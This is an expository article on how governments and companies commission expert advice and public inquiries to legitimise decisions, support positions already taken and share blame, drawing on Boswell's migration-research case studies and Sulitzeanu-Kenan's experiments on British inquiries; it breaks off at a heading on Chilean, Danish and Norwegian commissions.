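# Expert advice used for legitimation and blame-sharing

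## What expert advice does for the people who commission it

Governments, companies and other organisations regularly pay specialists for advice. Academics write research reports for ministries, consultants review company plans, banks value takeovers, and committees of scientists or judges examine policies or disasters. The person or body that commissions the advice and keeps the power to decide, such as a minister or a board of directors, is called the principal. Principals usually justify the expense by saying that advice leads to better decisions. Political scientists and sociologists have argued since the 1970s that it can also show that the principal was careful, support a choice the principal has already made, or give someone else a share of the blame if the choice turns out badly.

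Britain's Labour government came to power in 1997 promising to base policy on evidence of "what works", and by the early 2000s the civil service was spending about £1.4 billion a year on policy-related research. Yet the political scientist Christina Boswell, who cites that figure in *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* (2009), describes a wide gap in many governments between policy and research findings, even when the ministry itself ordered the research. Some of these studies go unused because their recommendations are politically unfeasible. Researchers who work inside ministries often complain that they have little say in decisions.

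### Why organisations collect more information than they use

The organisation theorists Martha Feldman and James March set out the general form of this puzzle in their 1981 article *Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol*. In decision theory, information is worth what it adds to the expected result of a choice. Suppose a board is considering a factory with a 60% chance of gaining £10 million and a 40% chance of losing £10 million. Building it is worth £2 million on average. A survey that predicted the outcome with certainty would let the board build only in the good case, which is worth £6 million on average, so the board should pay up to £4 million for the survey. By this measure, the survey is worth nothing if the board would build regardless of the result.

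Eight to Late's *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012) summarises an article in which Feldman and March observed that people in organisations ask for reports they do not read, and act before receiving the information they requested. An organisation that sought information to make decisions would gather it before deciding, use whatever was relevant, and finish with what it had before asking for more.

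Some of the reasons organisations collect more information than they use are mundane. People can absorb only so much. The staff who collect data often don't use it themselves, and they have reason to collect a lot. Organisations also monitor for problems, as when a firm tracks sales against targets, and most of that information goes unused until something goes wrong. Managers with rival plans supply slanted figures, which others discount and answer with more figures. Decision makers know that people will judge their choices in hindsight, so they try to gather information on more possibilities than they can consider.

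Feldman and March thought that another cause mattered more. Modern organisations prize rational choice, so asking for information makes a decision maker look rational and competent. It also reassures superiors and outsiders that the decision is sound, whether or not anyone uses the answer. The requests continue because a manager who orders one more study looks more careful than one who does not, however many studies they already have. But outsiders can't tell whether a report went unread because its reader was overloaded or because the reader never meant to open it, so unread reports alone are poor evidence that an organisation commissioned them for show.

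### Three uses of advice

The usual explanations for neglected research are that electoral pressure overrides it, that officials lack the time or skill to use it, or that researchers write things nobody can apply. Boswell grants that each has some truth, but argues that none can explain why governments go on commissioning research, since a minister who expects voters to overrule the experts has little reason to hire more. She argues that the people who commission research value it for three different things.

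Instrumental use means using advice to choose or improve a decision. An education ministry consults population forecasts to decide where to open schools.

Organisations make legitimising use of advice when they commission it to show that they are competent and make sound decisions, regardless of its content. For example, an immigration agency sets up a research unit and points to it when asking parliament for a bigger budget.

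Substantiating use means citing advice to lend authority to a position already held. For example, a minister who has decided on longer prison sentences might commission a study of deterrence to quote against the opposition.

Boswell calls the last two symbolic, because they raise the credibility of an organisation or a policy without improving either. An agency that wants only to look well informed can accept research that criticises it, and need not read it, but the minister with the sentencing policy needs a study that supports it, or at least one with a helpful paragraph to quote. Boswell expects substantiating use mostly in highly contested areas of policy, and legitimising use where the surrounding culture values knowledge highly. She later applied the scheme to migration policy in the European Commission, Germany and Britain.

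She criticizes an older view, common among rational-choice theorists, that expertise is merely a tool interest groups use to make their demands look respectable. That view doesn't explain why the tactic works. A study can lend weight to a policy only if the audience already respects studies.

One difficulty with the scheme is that a single report can serve several uses. A ministry can order a report to gain time and then learn from it, and its officials may want it for different reasons. When asked why they value research, policymakers tend to give the instrumental answer, that it fills gaps in their knowledge, and many probably believe it.

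### Adopting a practice without carrying it out

*Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, argues that an organisation may adopt a procedure for the rewards of appearing well run and leave its work unchanged. Laws, professions and public opinion shape ideas about what a proper organisation should have, such as a personnel department, a safety programme or an economics unit. Meyer and Rowan call these ideas myths because people take them for granted without checking whether they work in the case at hand. An organisation that adopts the expected structures gains support, money and a better chance of survival, whether or not they make it more efficient. Without them, it risks being accused of negligence.

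The structures an organisation is expected to have often fit its daily work badly. Meyer and Rowan describe decoupling as the usual response, in which the organisation keeps a gap between its formal structure and what its members actually do. It hands the work to professionals, states its goals vaguely and avoids close inspection, which would expose the gap. Hospitals, in their account, count the patients they treat and try to ignore information about cure rates. Symbolic adoption means formally taking on a practice or an adviser while making day-to-day decisions as before. Meyer and Rowan mention consultants in this context, who bring "external blessings" on an organisation and are often hard to justify by any rise in productivity.

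Meyer and Rowan did not regard decoupling as fraud. Staff who believe in the formal structure often put a lot of informal effort into making things work. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupled organisations are better or worse for society in the long run.

Their evidence came mostly from schools and illustrative examples. The management scholars James Westphal and Edward Zajac later measured decoupling across large numbers of companies, starting with the long-term incentive plan, which pays executives if the company meets profit targets over several years. Investors had been pressing for such plans to make managers serve shareholders. *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (1994) studied 570 of the largest American corporations over two decades and found that many announced a plan and then made little use of it. For 54% of the plans, the companies granted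 no shares. The gap between announcement and use was more common where the chief executive was powerful and where past results were poor.

In *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, Westphal and Zajac (1998) used data on more than 400 corporations over ten years and found that share prices rose when a company adopted a plan, even if it did not carry the plan out. Adoption also made other reforms less likely, including ones that would have weakened the chief executive's hold on the board. An unused plan therefore still benefited the executive who announced it.

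Share buybacks gave a similar result. In a buyback plan, the board authorises the company to buy a stated number of its own shares, usually without saying when. *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) studied a sample of large American firms that adopted 544 such plans between September 1986 and December 1990, up from 148 in the previous five years. In an average year, the firms bought 9% of the shares their plans allowed. They bought less when the chief executive had more power over the board, measured by factors such as long tenure, having directors appointed during that tenure, and also chairing the board. They also bought less when their directors sat on the boards of other companies that had left plans unfulfilled, which suggests that executives learned from one another that they could get away with it.

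Firms can have innocent reasons for not completing a buyback, such as a price war or a new project that needs the cash. Westphal and Zajac controlled for cash flow, debt, size and performance, and argued that such surprises should not happen more often to firms with powerful chief executives. That seems right, but the effect of power is small. They estimated that a firm one standard deviation higher on the index of the chief executive's power bought about 0.4 percentage points less of its available shares in a year, against that average of 9%. Boardroom politics can explain some of the gap between plan and practice, but most of it must come from elsewhere. Investors' reaction is in some ways more telling. Kellogg Insight (2008) reports that in Westphal and Zajac's later work on 1980 to 1994, the stock market reacted more favorably to buyback plans over time, while the share of plans that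 firms carried out fell.

These studies apply to expert advice only by analogy, since a buyback plan is a promise, not advice. The analogy is close in the respect that matters here, because in both cases outsiders see the announcement and rarely check what happens afterward.

### Avoiding blame

An organisation may want credibility at any time, but it wants protection from blame mainly when something fails. Expert advice can help with both. Blame avoidance means acting to reduce the blame one expects for a bad outcome, even if this makes the outcome somewhat worse.

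The motive to avoid blame is strong because losses draw more blame than equal gains draw credit. In a 1986 article on the politics of blame avoidance, the political scientist Kent Weaver argued from this that politicians often care more about escaping blame than about winning credit. The imbalance is partly psychological, since experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had shown that people typically weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. People who lose a benefit or a job also know it, know whom to hold responsible, and have a reason to organise. Those who gain a little may never connect the gain with a decision, and they tend to regard competent government as their due.

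The factory from the earlier example shows what follows. Suppose the chief executive's standing would rise by 10 points if the factory made its £10 million and fall by 20 if it lost the same amount. The expected change is then 6 minus 8, a loss of 2 points, and a self-interested chief executive drops a project that would have been good for the company on average. Now suppose that a consultant's report in favour of the factory would take half the blame for a failure. The sum becomes 6 minus 4, a gain of 2, and the project goes ahead. The report has contained no new information at all, and the chief executive would have been glad to pay for it. (The numbers are invented. Whether outside advice really absorbs half the blame, or any of it, is something to be found out case by case.)

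In this example the cover helped the company. It can as easily do harm, when a principal rejects a better option that is harder to defend in favour of one an adviser will endorse. Meyer and Rowan had described the same protection without the arithmetic, noting that managers whose plans have failed can use the economic analysis behind them to show investors and superiors that they followed prudent procedures, even if no one ever read, understood or believed the analysis. Advice is only one kind of cover. The political scientist Christopher Hood has catalogued others, including delegation to separate public bodies.

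### Research that changes minds slowly

Carol Weiss, a Harvard scholar who studied how American officials used social science, wrote in a 1977 article that officials turn to research less for solutions than to orient themselves to a problem. In *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (1980), she added that research only occasionally supplies an "answer" that policymakers then apply. Instead, its findings gradually enter general circulation, and policy often accumulates through many small steps, with no single moment when someone could consult a report and choose. She called this the enlightenment function of research. A study of prisons that a minister rejects may still lead officials, ten years later, to ask about reoffending where they used to ask about escapes.

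*The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (Weiss, 1979) distinguishes seven ways people speak of using research, one of which is tactical. According to AcaWiki's summary of the article, agencies sometimes fund research to deflect criticism, or to build a group of grateful academics who will defend them when Congress reviews their budget. Weiss objected to the inference that research made no difference if nobody acted on it.

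Boswell replies that enlightenment is a slower form of instrumental use, since it still assumes that officials value research for its influence on policy. This is fair as far as it goes, but the delay matters a good deal for evidence. If Weiss is right, researchers who look for effects a year or two after a report will miss many of them and overestimate symbolic use. Her theory is hard to refute, though, because one can claim that almost any ignored report will have influence later. It also doesn't account for advice that a principal commissions after making the decision. Both accounts can be true of the same report, since a minister may order it purely for cover and it may still change the minds of the officials who have to read it.

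### Telling the uses apart

Motives are hard to observe, but outsiders can often check four things about a piece of advice.

One sign of whether advice influenced a decision is its timing. Advice that arrives afterwards cannot have guided the choice, though it may still affect how the principal carries it out. Late consultation is familiar in business. Westphal, Zhu and Kunapuli (2021), in *Leader Communication About Crowdsourcing and Participative Management*, drew on their article about leaders who seek input on strategy "when the train has left the station". Dates can mislead, since a minister may have decided privately months before the official announcement. Seeking advice before the decision also proves little by itself, because an organisation that wants to look careful will ask first.

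It also matters whether the adviser could have said no. That depends on who picked the adviser, who wrote the question, whether the fee or the next contract was tied to the answer, and whether the adviser could publish without permission. A panel that may consider only how to carry out a policy cannot advise against it. The decision-theory test from the factory example applies here. If no answer the adviser could have given would have changed the principal's choice, the advice had no instrumental value, however good it was.

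Whether the principal answered contrary advice is often the easiest of the four to document. A principal who wants to decide well has to deal with objections, and usually leaves a trace of doing so, such as a reply, a changed assumption or a stated reason for going ahead anyway. Overruling an adviser with reasons is a proper way to use advice. Leaving an objection unanswered, or dropping it from a summary, is more suspicious.

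The last question is whether the advice changed anything, which depends on what the principal would otherwise have done. The best evidence is a draft written before the advice came in; without one, the comparison is guesswork. A lack of change does not show that the principal ignored the advice, because a good adviser will sometimes confirm a good plan. If Weiss is right about how long research takes to have an effect, a lack of change in the first year is also weak evidence that the advice had no influence. Slower effects can be found only by checking later whether officials have begun to use the report's categories and questions.

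## Migration research in the European Commission, Germany and Britain

Between 2000 and 2005, three public bodies responsible for immigration started their own research programmes: the British Home Office, the European Commission's department for justice and home affairs, and Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees. All three said the research would improve policy. Boswell compared them in her 2009 book and concluded that this aim explained only part of how they used the research.

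### When each use prevails

Boswell (2008) set out the theory behind the comparison a year earlier, in *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge*. She assumes that public agencies mainly seek legitimacy, meaning acceptance by their own staff, whose loyalty they need, and by the outsiders they depend on, such as ministers, parliaments and interest groups. Other scholars had assumed that agencies try to gain power or to fulfil their mandates. Agencies have little reason to seek more support unless they fear losing their budget or remit to a rival. If they do, they will offer whatever their critics respect, which is sometimes research.

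Boswell borrows a distinction from the organisation theorist Nils Brunsson between action organisations, which earn support through results, and political organisations, which earn it through what they say and decide. People judge a fire brigade by how well it puts out fires, and a parliamentary committee mostly by its statements and votes. An action organisation that notices a gap in its knowledge has good reason to commission research and apply it, because better work will bring it support. A political organisation can gain support just by showing that it consults research, provided that the people around it value research. Boswell therefore expects action organisations to use research instrumentally and political ones to use it for legitimation.

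Substantiating use depends more on the policy area, and either kind of organisation may use research this way. It requires that people disagree about the policy and accept evidence as a way of settling the disagreement. Boswell calls this a technocratic mode of settlement. In a democratic mode, popular support decides, usually because the dispute is about values or interests. A study of what immigrants pay in tax helps a minister whose opponents complain about the cost of immigration, but does nothing to persuade opponents who dislike immigration for other reasons.

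These conditions overlap. Insecurity encourages all three uses, and a political organisation in a contested field has a motive for at least two. Boswell therefore also lists the signs an observer should expect from each use.

| | Instrumental use | Legitimising use | Substantiating use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where she expects it | Organisations judged by results that know they lack information | Organisations judged by words and decisions, among people who value research | Contested policy areas where both sides accept evidence |
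| Choice of topics | Follows performance targets | Only loosely tied to policy goals | Follows the lines of the dispute |
| Decision makers' interest | Close, including in the findings | Slight | In conclusions that help their case |
| Publicity | Of no particular importance | Wide | Aimed at the people they need to persuade |

### The European Commission

The Commission's Directorate-General Justice, Liberty and Security came close to a pure political organisation. Its commissioner did not face election, it had little part in carrying out policy, and national governments resisted its attempts to develop common rules. National newspapers rarely held it to account for what happened at borders or in reception centres. In the chapter *The European Commission* (2009), Boswell identifies it as the most likely of the three bodies to use research symbolically.

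In 2002 the department set up the European Migration Network, a consortium of research bodies from fifteen member states, to supply data and studies on immigration and asylum. European leaders had called for such a network at their Laeken summit. The department had no clear idea of what the network should study, but it wanted independent researchers of good reputation, led by a scientific coordinator.

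That plan failed. Interior ministries wanted to choose their own representatives, and most preferred to send an official. Commission staff also stopped believing that independent researchers would shield them from blame. A senior official told Boswell that someone would always put the findings to political use, and that the Commission would be responsible for whatever the network did, even with independent experts. The network came to consist mostly of government officials, and the Commission coordinated it.

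The network's first large study, on the impact of immigration on Europe's societies, was far too ambitious. Many national reports came in late, the summary caused a row, and the Commission cancelled a launch planned for summer 2005, then published a heavily edited version in March 2006. Later studies were narrower but often came too late. The network published a study of asylum reception systems in May 2006, when the relevant directive was already in force, and expected to finish one on voluntary return several months after governments had discussed the subject.

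Few officials outside the small group that ran the network knew of its studies. The people drafting proposals went to research institutes and conferences instead. Meanwhile, the Commission printed glossy brochures in large numbers and sent the first reports, with letters from the Director-General, to members of the European Parliament and other officials. It made a particular effort to publicise the network before the 2007 negotiations on its legal basis.

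The department's advertising of studies that its own drafters had not heard of is better evidence of legitimising use than the studies' lateness, which Boswell attributes to poor coordination with policymakers. But the network's purpose shifted around 2004 and 2005, when its managers began to talk about supporting decisions and timed new studies to come out before planned proposals. Senior officials also saw the studies as a way to win arguments. They chose topics such as migrants in the health sector, which was too sensitive for open negotiation, hoping that governments would get used to discussing them. Political scientists call this "softening up". This is an unusual form of substantiating use, because producing a study helps the Commission's case even if the findings do not.

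### The German federal office

Germany's office began in 1953 as an agency for processing asylum claims. An immigration law that came into force in January 2005 made it responsible for integration courses and required it to carry out research on managing migration. The office began recruiting researchers in late 2004. The law created the research group, so the group's work could not have shaped the law, but it might have shaped how officials applied it.

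The researchers mostly chose their own topics at first. Boswell (2015), in *Cultures of Knowledge Use in Policymaking*, found that the Interior Ministry had shown little interest in what they studied. But the agency's president wanted it to be known as a "competence centre", and told the group to aim for page three of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, a leading national newspaper. The social scientists felt out of place among the agency's lawyers, and some managers thought they did no work.

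During 2005 the ministry discovered the group and sent it many requests. One concerned a law that assigned ethnic Germans arriving from Eastern Europe to particular regions. Opponents had challenged the law as unconstitutional, and the ministry wanted material to defend it. The researchers surveyed migrants and local authorities for a year and a half and delivered a 200-page report. The ministry received it well, though a much shorter study would have been enough. The report did not directly answer the ministry's main question, whether dispersing people helped them to integrate.

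This looks like an attempt at substantiating use that honest social science hindered. Boswell nevertheless judges that the group mainly served the office's reputation. The office's integration department preferred more specialised advice from elsewhere, and managers chose an independent group over one that took orders from other departments.

The group's independence made it more impressive to outsiders, but also freer to report unwelcome findings, which suggests that managers wanted real advice. However, the office protected the researchers' freedom while much of the agency regarded their work as irrelevant, which counts against this more generous reading.

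The German case also fits the theory less neatly than the Commission's. The Federal Office processes claims and runs courses, so people can judge it by its results, and one might have expected it to use research instrumentally. Boswell's chapter *The German Federal Office for Migration and Refugees* (2009) attributes the outcome to the German civil service's reliance on expertise for its authority and to fierce rivalry among the agencies dealing with migration. This is plausible, but it adds national culture, which is not among the conditions in the 2008 article. The condition for substantiating use fits the evidence better. The German government tried to make the debate over labour migration more technical, but the debate stayed on values and interests, and politicians made surprisingly little use of research.

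Vinzenz Kratzer's later study, *Governmental Migration Research in Germany*, traces the growth of practically relevant knowledge in the office's research from 2005 to 2015. The researchers gained some influence in the bureaucracy, but Kratzer argues that they did so by producing uncontroversial, depoliticised work. Boswell interviewed the group in February 2008, so she may have seen it at an early stage.

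### The British Home Office

The Home Office had to show results because newspapers followed asylum numbers closely and the Treasury tied departments' funding to published performance targets. Boswell's chapter *The British Home Office* (2009) therefore predicts that the department would use research instrumentally. In 2000 the department launched the Immigration Research and Statistics Service with twelve new research posts, as part of a wider drive that brought in more than 100 specialists.

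Some of the research came early enough to influence policy. In 1999 a strategy unit in the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister, began a study of migration's social and economic effects. It found strong evidence that immigration benefited the economy, which helped Home Office officials who wanted to admit more workers. A later study estimated that immigrants had contributed £2.5 billion more to public finances in 1999–2000 than they had received, and ministers repeatedly quoted this figure. However, advisers to the prime minister were already hearing about labour shortages from other parts of government, so the research may have strengthened a position that was forming anyway.

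The Immigration and Nationality Directorate, the part of the Home Office that ran immigration control, was much less keen. It paid half the cost of the research service and complained that the results were useless to it. One former official told Boswell that staff found meetings about research a chore, because the agenda would have changed by the time an answer arrived. In 2004 the Home Office moved the researchers into the directorate. Each project now needed a form stating its purpose and expected outcome, and a board's approval. Narrow studies of particular operations largely replaced the broad ones. In 2007 the government's Office of Science and Innovation criticised the Home Office for spending too much effort on "fire-fighting" and too little on looking ahead.

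A single directorate could use asylum research in different ways. A 2002 report by Vaughan Robinson and Jeremy Segrott on why asylum seekers chose one country over another contradicted the belief that asylum law made a major difference to their choice. Many in the directorate disliked the report, but an official who advised on policy soon afterwards said it had been part of the background to that advice. This is close to the slow influence that Weiss described.

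The same year, the Treasury and the employment ministry wanted to let asylum seekers work, and the Home Office objected that this would attract more of them. It cited research it had commissioned from Swansea on how social networks spread information about destinations, although the findings did not directly support the objection. A former official said the department would mention in one paragraph of a document that it had commissioned research on what attracted asylum seekers, then express concern about the right to work in the next, so that readers would connect the two themselves.

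The directorate's operational staff handled publicity as the table predicts for instrumental use. They saw nothing to gain from publishing, and some reports went unpublished for up to two years. But they were also reluctant to release findings that might contradict policy, which has more to do with avoiding embarrassment than with instrumental use.

Boswell found that the German office held research in higher regard than the British office, which used it more. She concludes that national culture affects how much an agency uses research to look competent, but that the style of political debate and the pressure to deliver results matter more for the other two uses.

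### How far timing and readership reveal motive

For the Commission, Boswell interviewed nine Commission and national officials, had ten members of the department fill in a questionnaire, sat in on three network meetings and analysed documents. For Germany and Britain she used interviews, websites, policy papers and the research itself. She calls the Commission study a "plausibility probe" and says she chose an organisation and a policy area that made symbolic use likely. The study can therefore show that such use happens, but not how common it is. All three bodies had set up research programmes in a contested field, so the comparison can't show what a secure agency in an uncontested field would do.

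The main weakness is that Boswell has to infer officials' motives. Reports can arrive late or go unread because of bad planning as easily as indifference. Lateness and neglect are also not separate evidence, since drafters have little reason to read a study about a directive that is already in force. Publicity is ambiguous too, because officials who sincerely believe in a research unit will still advertise it when its budget or legal status is at stake.

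What officials say does not settle whether research was used symbolically. The officials who ran the European network said it helped policymakers, and Boswell takes this partly as an attempt to make the network look legitimate. She may well be right, given how few policymakers had heard of it. But on this reading, an official's claim that a unit is useful counts as evidence of symbolic use almost as readily as an admission that nobody reads its work.

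Later scholars have not always distinguished instrumental from substantiating use in the same way. Natter (2024), in *Researching the Politics of Knowledge in Migration Policy*, gives the Home Office's economic research as an example of instrumental use, because it supplied evidence for a more liberal labour migration policy. Boswell's 2015 chapter, which she cites, treats the same research as a prime example of substantiating use. The two agree on the facts but differ over whether the research influenced ministers' policy or only helped them justify it.

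### The case for instrumental use

Boswell's own evidence supports a good argument that these bodies wanted research for its content. All three units were new and hired people who didn't know the work of government to serve officials who had never commissioned social science. Their first studies were predictably too broad and too slow. Within about four years, the British and European bodies had reorganised towards useful work, and the German ministry had begun ordering studies. If the Home Office had cared only about appearances, it would have had no reason to replace research that attracted attention with dull internal evaluations.

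Low readership is also weaker evidence than it looks, because research can be worth its cost even if most studies fail. In an invented example, each study costs £100,000 and one in ten leads to a policy improvement worth £2 million. Ten studies would then cost £1 million and return £2 million, although nine of them changed nothing. An observer who sampled a few reports from a unit's early years would probably find only failures.

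This argument fits the Home Office after 2004 well and Germany after 2005 fairly well, but it is less convincing about how the programmes began. The Commission and the German office both created research bodies before deciding what they needed to find out, and the British service started with objectives that one of its researchers called ill-defined, whereas an agency with a pressing question usually begins with that question. The founders may still have sincerely believed that research would prove useful. Boswell allows for something like this when she says that symbolic use need not be calculated, and that officials may follow the procedure because it seems proper. This makes her account more realistic but harder to distinguish from its rival, because officials who sincerely believe in research but never use it leave the same evidence as officials who wanted it for show.

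### Targets and deliberate ignorance

In 2008 Boswell treated research that follows performance targets as evidence of instrumental use, but she later argued that targets are themselves partly symbolic (Boswell 2018, "Performance measurement and the production of trust", the opening chapter of her book *Manufacturing Political Trust*). Politicians adopt them to show voters that they are serious and to reassure themselves that they control the civil service, and keep using them despite widely acknowledging their faults. Home Office research that served an asylum target may therefore have indirectly helped to send a signal. Yet precise targets also make decoupling harder, because an agency that has promised a number must either produce it or explain why it did not. According to a University of Edinburgh summary of her work on British asylum targets, the early ones measured administrative processes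 and largely failed to get a message across, so senior politicians invented simpler ones outside the official system.

The standing that research gave British ministers did not last either. Power to Persuade's *Can debates on immigration be ‘evidence-based’* describes how British political speeches often mentioned the economic benefits of immigration until the mid-2000s, after which their tone was very different. Once the argument moved away from economics, those findings gave ministers much less political cover.

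The larger revision concerns research that officials never commission. In 2008 Boswell linked a lack of interest in research to secure organisations that saw no gaps in their knowledge. In *Migration Control and Strategies of Knowledge Production*, the introduction to a book on France, Germany and Britain since the 1960s, Boswell and Chabal (2023) argue that insecure governments may also prefer not to know about migrants without legal status. A government that publishes a careful estimate of their number is likely to be asked why it hasn't acted, and it may lack both the means and the legal power to remove them. The book, *States of Ignorance* (2023), finds that British officials were fairly relaxed about what they did not know, while German officials felt that not knowing conflicted sharply with their duty to uphold the law.

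Boswell and Chabal distinguish such strategic ignorance from gaps in knowledge that arise because officials have limited time and money. They also argue that politicians want knowledge to win public support, while administrators want it to meet operational goals and keep up morale. This helps to explain why Home Office ministers could quote a study enthusiastically while the directorate thought its researchers were wasting their time.

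An agency seeking legitimacy may therefore commission a study or avoid one, depending on what it expects the study to find. This makes the theory more plausible but its predictions less definite. It also means that comparing existing research units will miss some of the most informative cases, in which officials could have investigated a question but chose not to.

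## Public inquiries and expert commissions after a crisis

After a fatal fire or a hospital scandal, the public usually demands an investigation. British ministers may respond by appointing a public inquiry, a temporary body formally outside the government that investigates past events and reports to the public. *Public inquiries*, a guide from the think tank Institute for Government, cites the barrister Jason Beer, who thinks an inquiry should answer three questions: what happened, why it happened and who is to blame, and what can prevent it from happening again. Other countries appoint similar bodies, often called ad hoc commissions, many of which also advise on future policy.

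Inquiries have become much more common in Britain. *The New Politics of Public Inquiries* (Flinders, 2024) cites a count of 69 launched between 1990 and 2017, compared with 19 in the previous thirty years. A record 27 were under way in late 2025, including the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, according to Smart Thinking's summary of the Institute for Government's *How government inquiries succeed* (2025).

### What ministers control

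The Inquiries Act 2005 allows but does not require a minister to appoint an inquiry into events that have caused or could cause public concern. Ministers write the terms of reference, which set out what the inquiry may examine. They appoint the chair, set the budget, receive the report and decide whether to accept its recommendations.

These powers can limit the damage to a government. Narrow terms of reference can exclude decisions that ministers took themselves. A slow inquiry may report after the minister it investigates has moved to another job or lost an election. The average British inquiry takes two and a half years to report, and the longest took more than thirteen.

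Forum and Hesstvedt (2025), in *Party Representation on Government Advisory Commissions*, matched more than 15,000 members of Norwegian commissions with lists of election candidates from 1972 to 2023. They argue that party politicians play a larger part in these supposedly expert bodies than researchers had thought.

Governments have much less control over an inquiry while it is working. Israeli state commissions, for example, operate outside all three branches of government, and the Center for Israel Education attributes much of the public's trust in them to this independence. A government still decides whether to appoint one, and no law obliges it to follow the recommendations.

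### When ministers choose an inquiry

A study that covers only the crises that led to inquiries can't show why other crises did not. *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame*, by the political scientist Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2010), therefore includes British cases of both kinds from 1984 to 2003. It identifies 620 issues that led to no inquiry. Inquiries made up only 6.6% of all cases, or about 44.

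Because inquiries were so rare, he compared them with a random sample of the other issues and corrected his estimates for the sampling. Coders classified each issue by how close the blame came to the government. In the most common type, the blame was remote, falling on private individuals, companies or local authorities. He measured each issue's media salience by its coverage in national newspapers. His model also included the government's popularity, the prime minister in office, and whether ministers had already refused an inquiry into the same issue.

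Sulitzeanu-Kenan concluded that short-term blame avoidance, media salience and government popularity strongly influenced the decision to appoint an inquiry. A short-term motive makes sense, because a minister can announce an inquiry today and will not have to respond to its report for years.

Popularity is the most revealing of the three influences, because a government's standing in the polls has no bearing on what an investigator could discover about a train crash. A minister interested only in learning would ignore it. Heavy coverage is harder to interpret, since it may mean only that an accident was serious, and a serious accident may offer more to learn. The measure of blame is less solid because it depends on coders' judgements, and the coders agreed only moderately well.

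### Whether an inquiry reduces blame

Appointing an inquiry might protect a minister in two ways. The announcement might suggest that the minister has nothing to hide, and a favourable report might persuade people because a judge wrote it. The political scientist Gavin Drewry called the second tactic "harnessing a myth" in 1975, the myth being that judges stand apart from politics. Serving or retired judges chaired about two-thirds of notable British inquiries between 1990 and 2005.

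Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2006), in *If They Get It Right*, tested both ideas with survey experiments, which compare the judgements of randomly chosen groups who read different versions of a story. In July 2004 he recruited 474 British citizens online to read a news report about an arthritis drug that the Department of Health had approved and that later turned out to be dangerous. He based the story on Opren, a real drug withdrawn in 1982 after 83 deaths. He excluded anyone who failed simple questions about the story, leaving 399 participants.

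In the first experiment, half the participants also read that the health minister had appointed a senior judge to investigate "all aspects of the affair". The two groups held the minister about equally responsible (p = .95). With about a hundred people in each group, Sulitzeanu-Kenan could have missed a small effect but probably not a large one.

In the second experiment, participants read a verdict that either cleared the department or criticised it. Some read it as the conclusion of a judge's inquiry. Others read the same words as a speech in Parliament, by the health minister if the verdict was favourable and by the leader of the opposition if it was critical. The favourable verdict lowered the average rating of responsibility from 7.69 to 6.97 on a ten-point scale. It made no significant difference whether the words came from a judge or a politician.

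Participants also rated how credible the verdict was, meaning how free from bias they thought it:

| Source of the verdict | Clears the department | Criticises the department |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's inquiry | 4.13 | 6.22 |
| Politician's speech | 3.85 | 3.77 |

People found the judge more credible than a politician only when the judge criticised the government. Sulitzeanu-Kenan calls this conditional credibility. He suggests that many people have made up their minds by the time an inquiry reports, and want an authority to confirm their view. His participants thought the critical verdicts were more accurate than the favourable ones. As he acknowledges, a story in which the government seemed innocent might have produced a different result. A blunter report might also have changed more opinions, because participants rated the tone of the two verdicts less than one point apart on a ten-point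 scale.

In the first experiment, participants gave the drug safety agency an average responsibility rating of 8.05, the department 7.11 and the minister 6.05. This ranking is reasonable because the story placed most of the failure in the agency, but it suggests that ministers are protected more by their distance from a mistake than by investigating it.

The Hutton Inquiry followed the pattern of the second experiment. In July 2003 the British government appointed Lord Hutton, a senior judge, to investigate the death of David Kelly, a scientist who advised the Ministry of Defence. Lawyers and politicians praised how Hutton ran the inquiry, and he alarmed the government by refusing to let ministers see drafts. His report largely cleared the government. In a YouGov poll at the end of January 2004, 55% of respondents called the report a whitewash and 26% thought it balanced. Tony Blair's ratings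 rose only slightly, and 54% wanted another judicial inquiry, this time into the Iraq war.

Critics also accuse ministers of appointing inquiries to kick an issue "into the long grass", where the public will forget it. *Scything the grass* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2007) compared press coverage of 18 British events that led to an inquiry with coverage of 22 that did not. Coverage faded no faster after ministers appointed an inquiry. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the accusation, but ministers did not choose the 18 events at random. If they appointed inquiries into the events most likely to stay in the news, the inquiries may still have shortened coverage.

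The research review *Blame Avoidance and Crisis Inquiries* (2020) likewise finds no evidence that appointing an inquiry reduces the amount of coverage. It also reports that an inquiry's independence makes people accept it as legitimate during the investigation, but matters little once they can judge the report.

Ministers may still benefit in ways that newspaper coverage doesn't measure. They can decline to answer questions until the inquiry reports, and legal conventions may hold back a parliamentary committee or a prosecutor in the meantime. Sulitzeanu-Kenan suggests that opponents and victims accept this pause because they expect a damaging report at the end. Nobody had tested this idea when he proposed it. He also thinks some ministers may be wrong about how much an inquiry will protect them.

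### Why an independent inquiry is a risky shield

An inquiry's independence makes it look trustworthy, but also allows its chair to condemn the minister who appointed it. The minister may therefore gain little from a favourable report, which many people will dismiss, and suffer a good deal of harm from a critical one. The former Labour politician Roy Hattersley argued that the public takes little notice when politicians abuse each other, but would take a high court judge's criticism of the government much more seriously.

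The experiment supports only part of this argument. Participants found the judge's criticism more credible than the opposition leader's, but did not hold the government more responsible after reading it. They read a single paragraph and answered at once, whereas after a real inquiry opponents can quote the judge for years, and newspapers that distrusted the opposition may repeat the criticism.

Governments often act as though they know inquiries are risky for them. The Institute for Government notes that Britain's recent inquiries into the Post Office scandal, infected blood and the violence at Orgreave followed earlier investigations and long campaigns. Ministers would have needed less persuading if they had seen an inquiry as easy cover. In Israel, polls in July 2024 and January 2025 found that about 70% of the public wanted a state commission on the failures surrounding the attack of 7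 October 2023. The Israel Democracy Institute, which ran the polls and favours a commission, says that support held up despite the government's efforts to delegitimise such commissions.

The risk is much smaller when the events happened under a rival party. In 1998 Blair's Labour government opened a second inquiry into Bloody Sunday, the shootings of 1972, which had happened under a Conservative government. Sulitzeanu-Kenan excluded such cases from his studies because he expected governments to use them to claim credit rather than avoid blame. In the opinion column *Labour is weaponising public inquries*, Wilson accuses the present government of welcoming inquiries that blame its opponents and resisting those that might implicate its own ministers. The column is not a study, but the risk would encourage the behaviour it describes.

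### Commissions in Chile, Denmark and Norway

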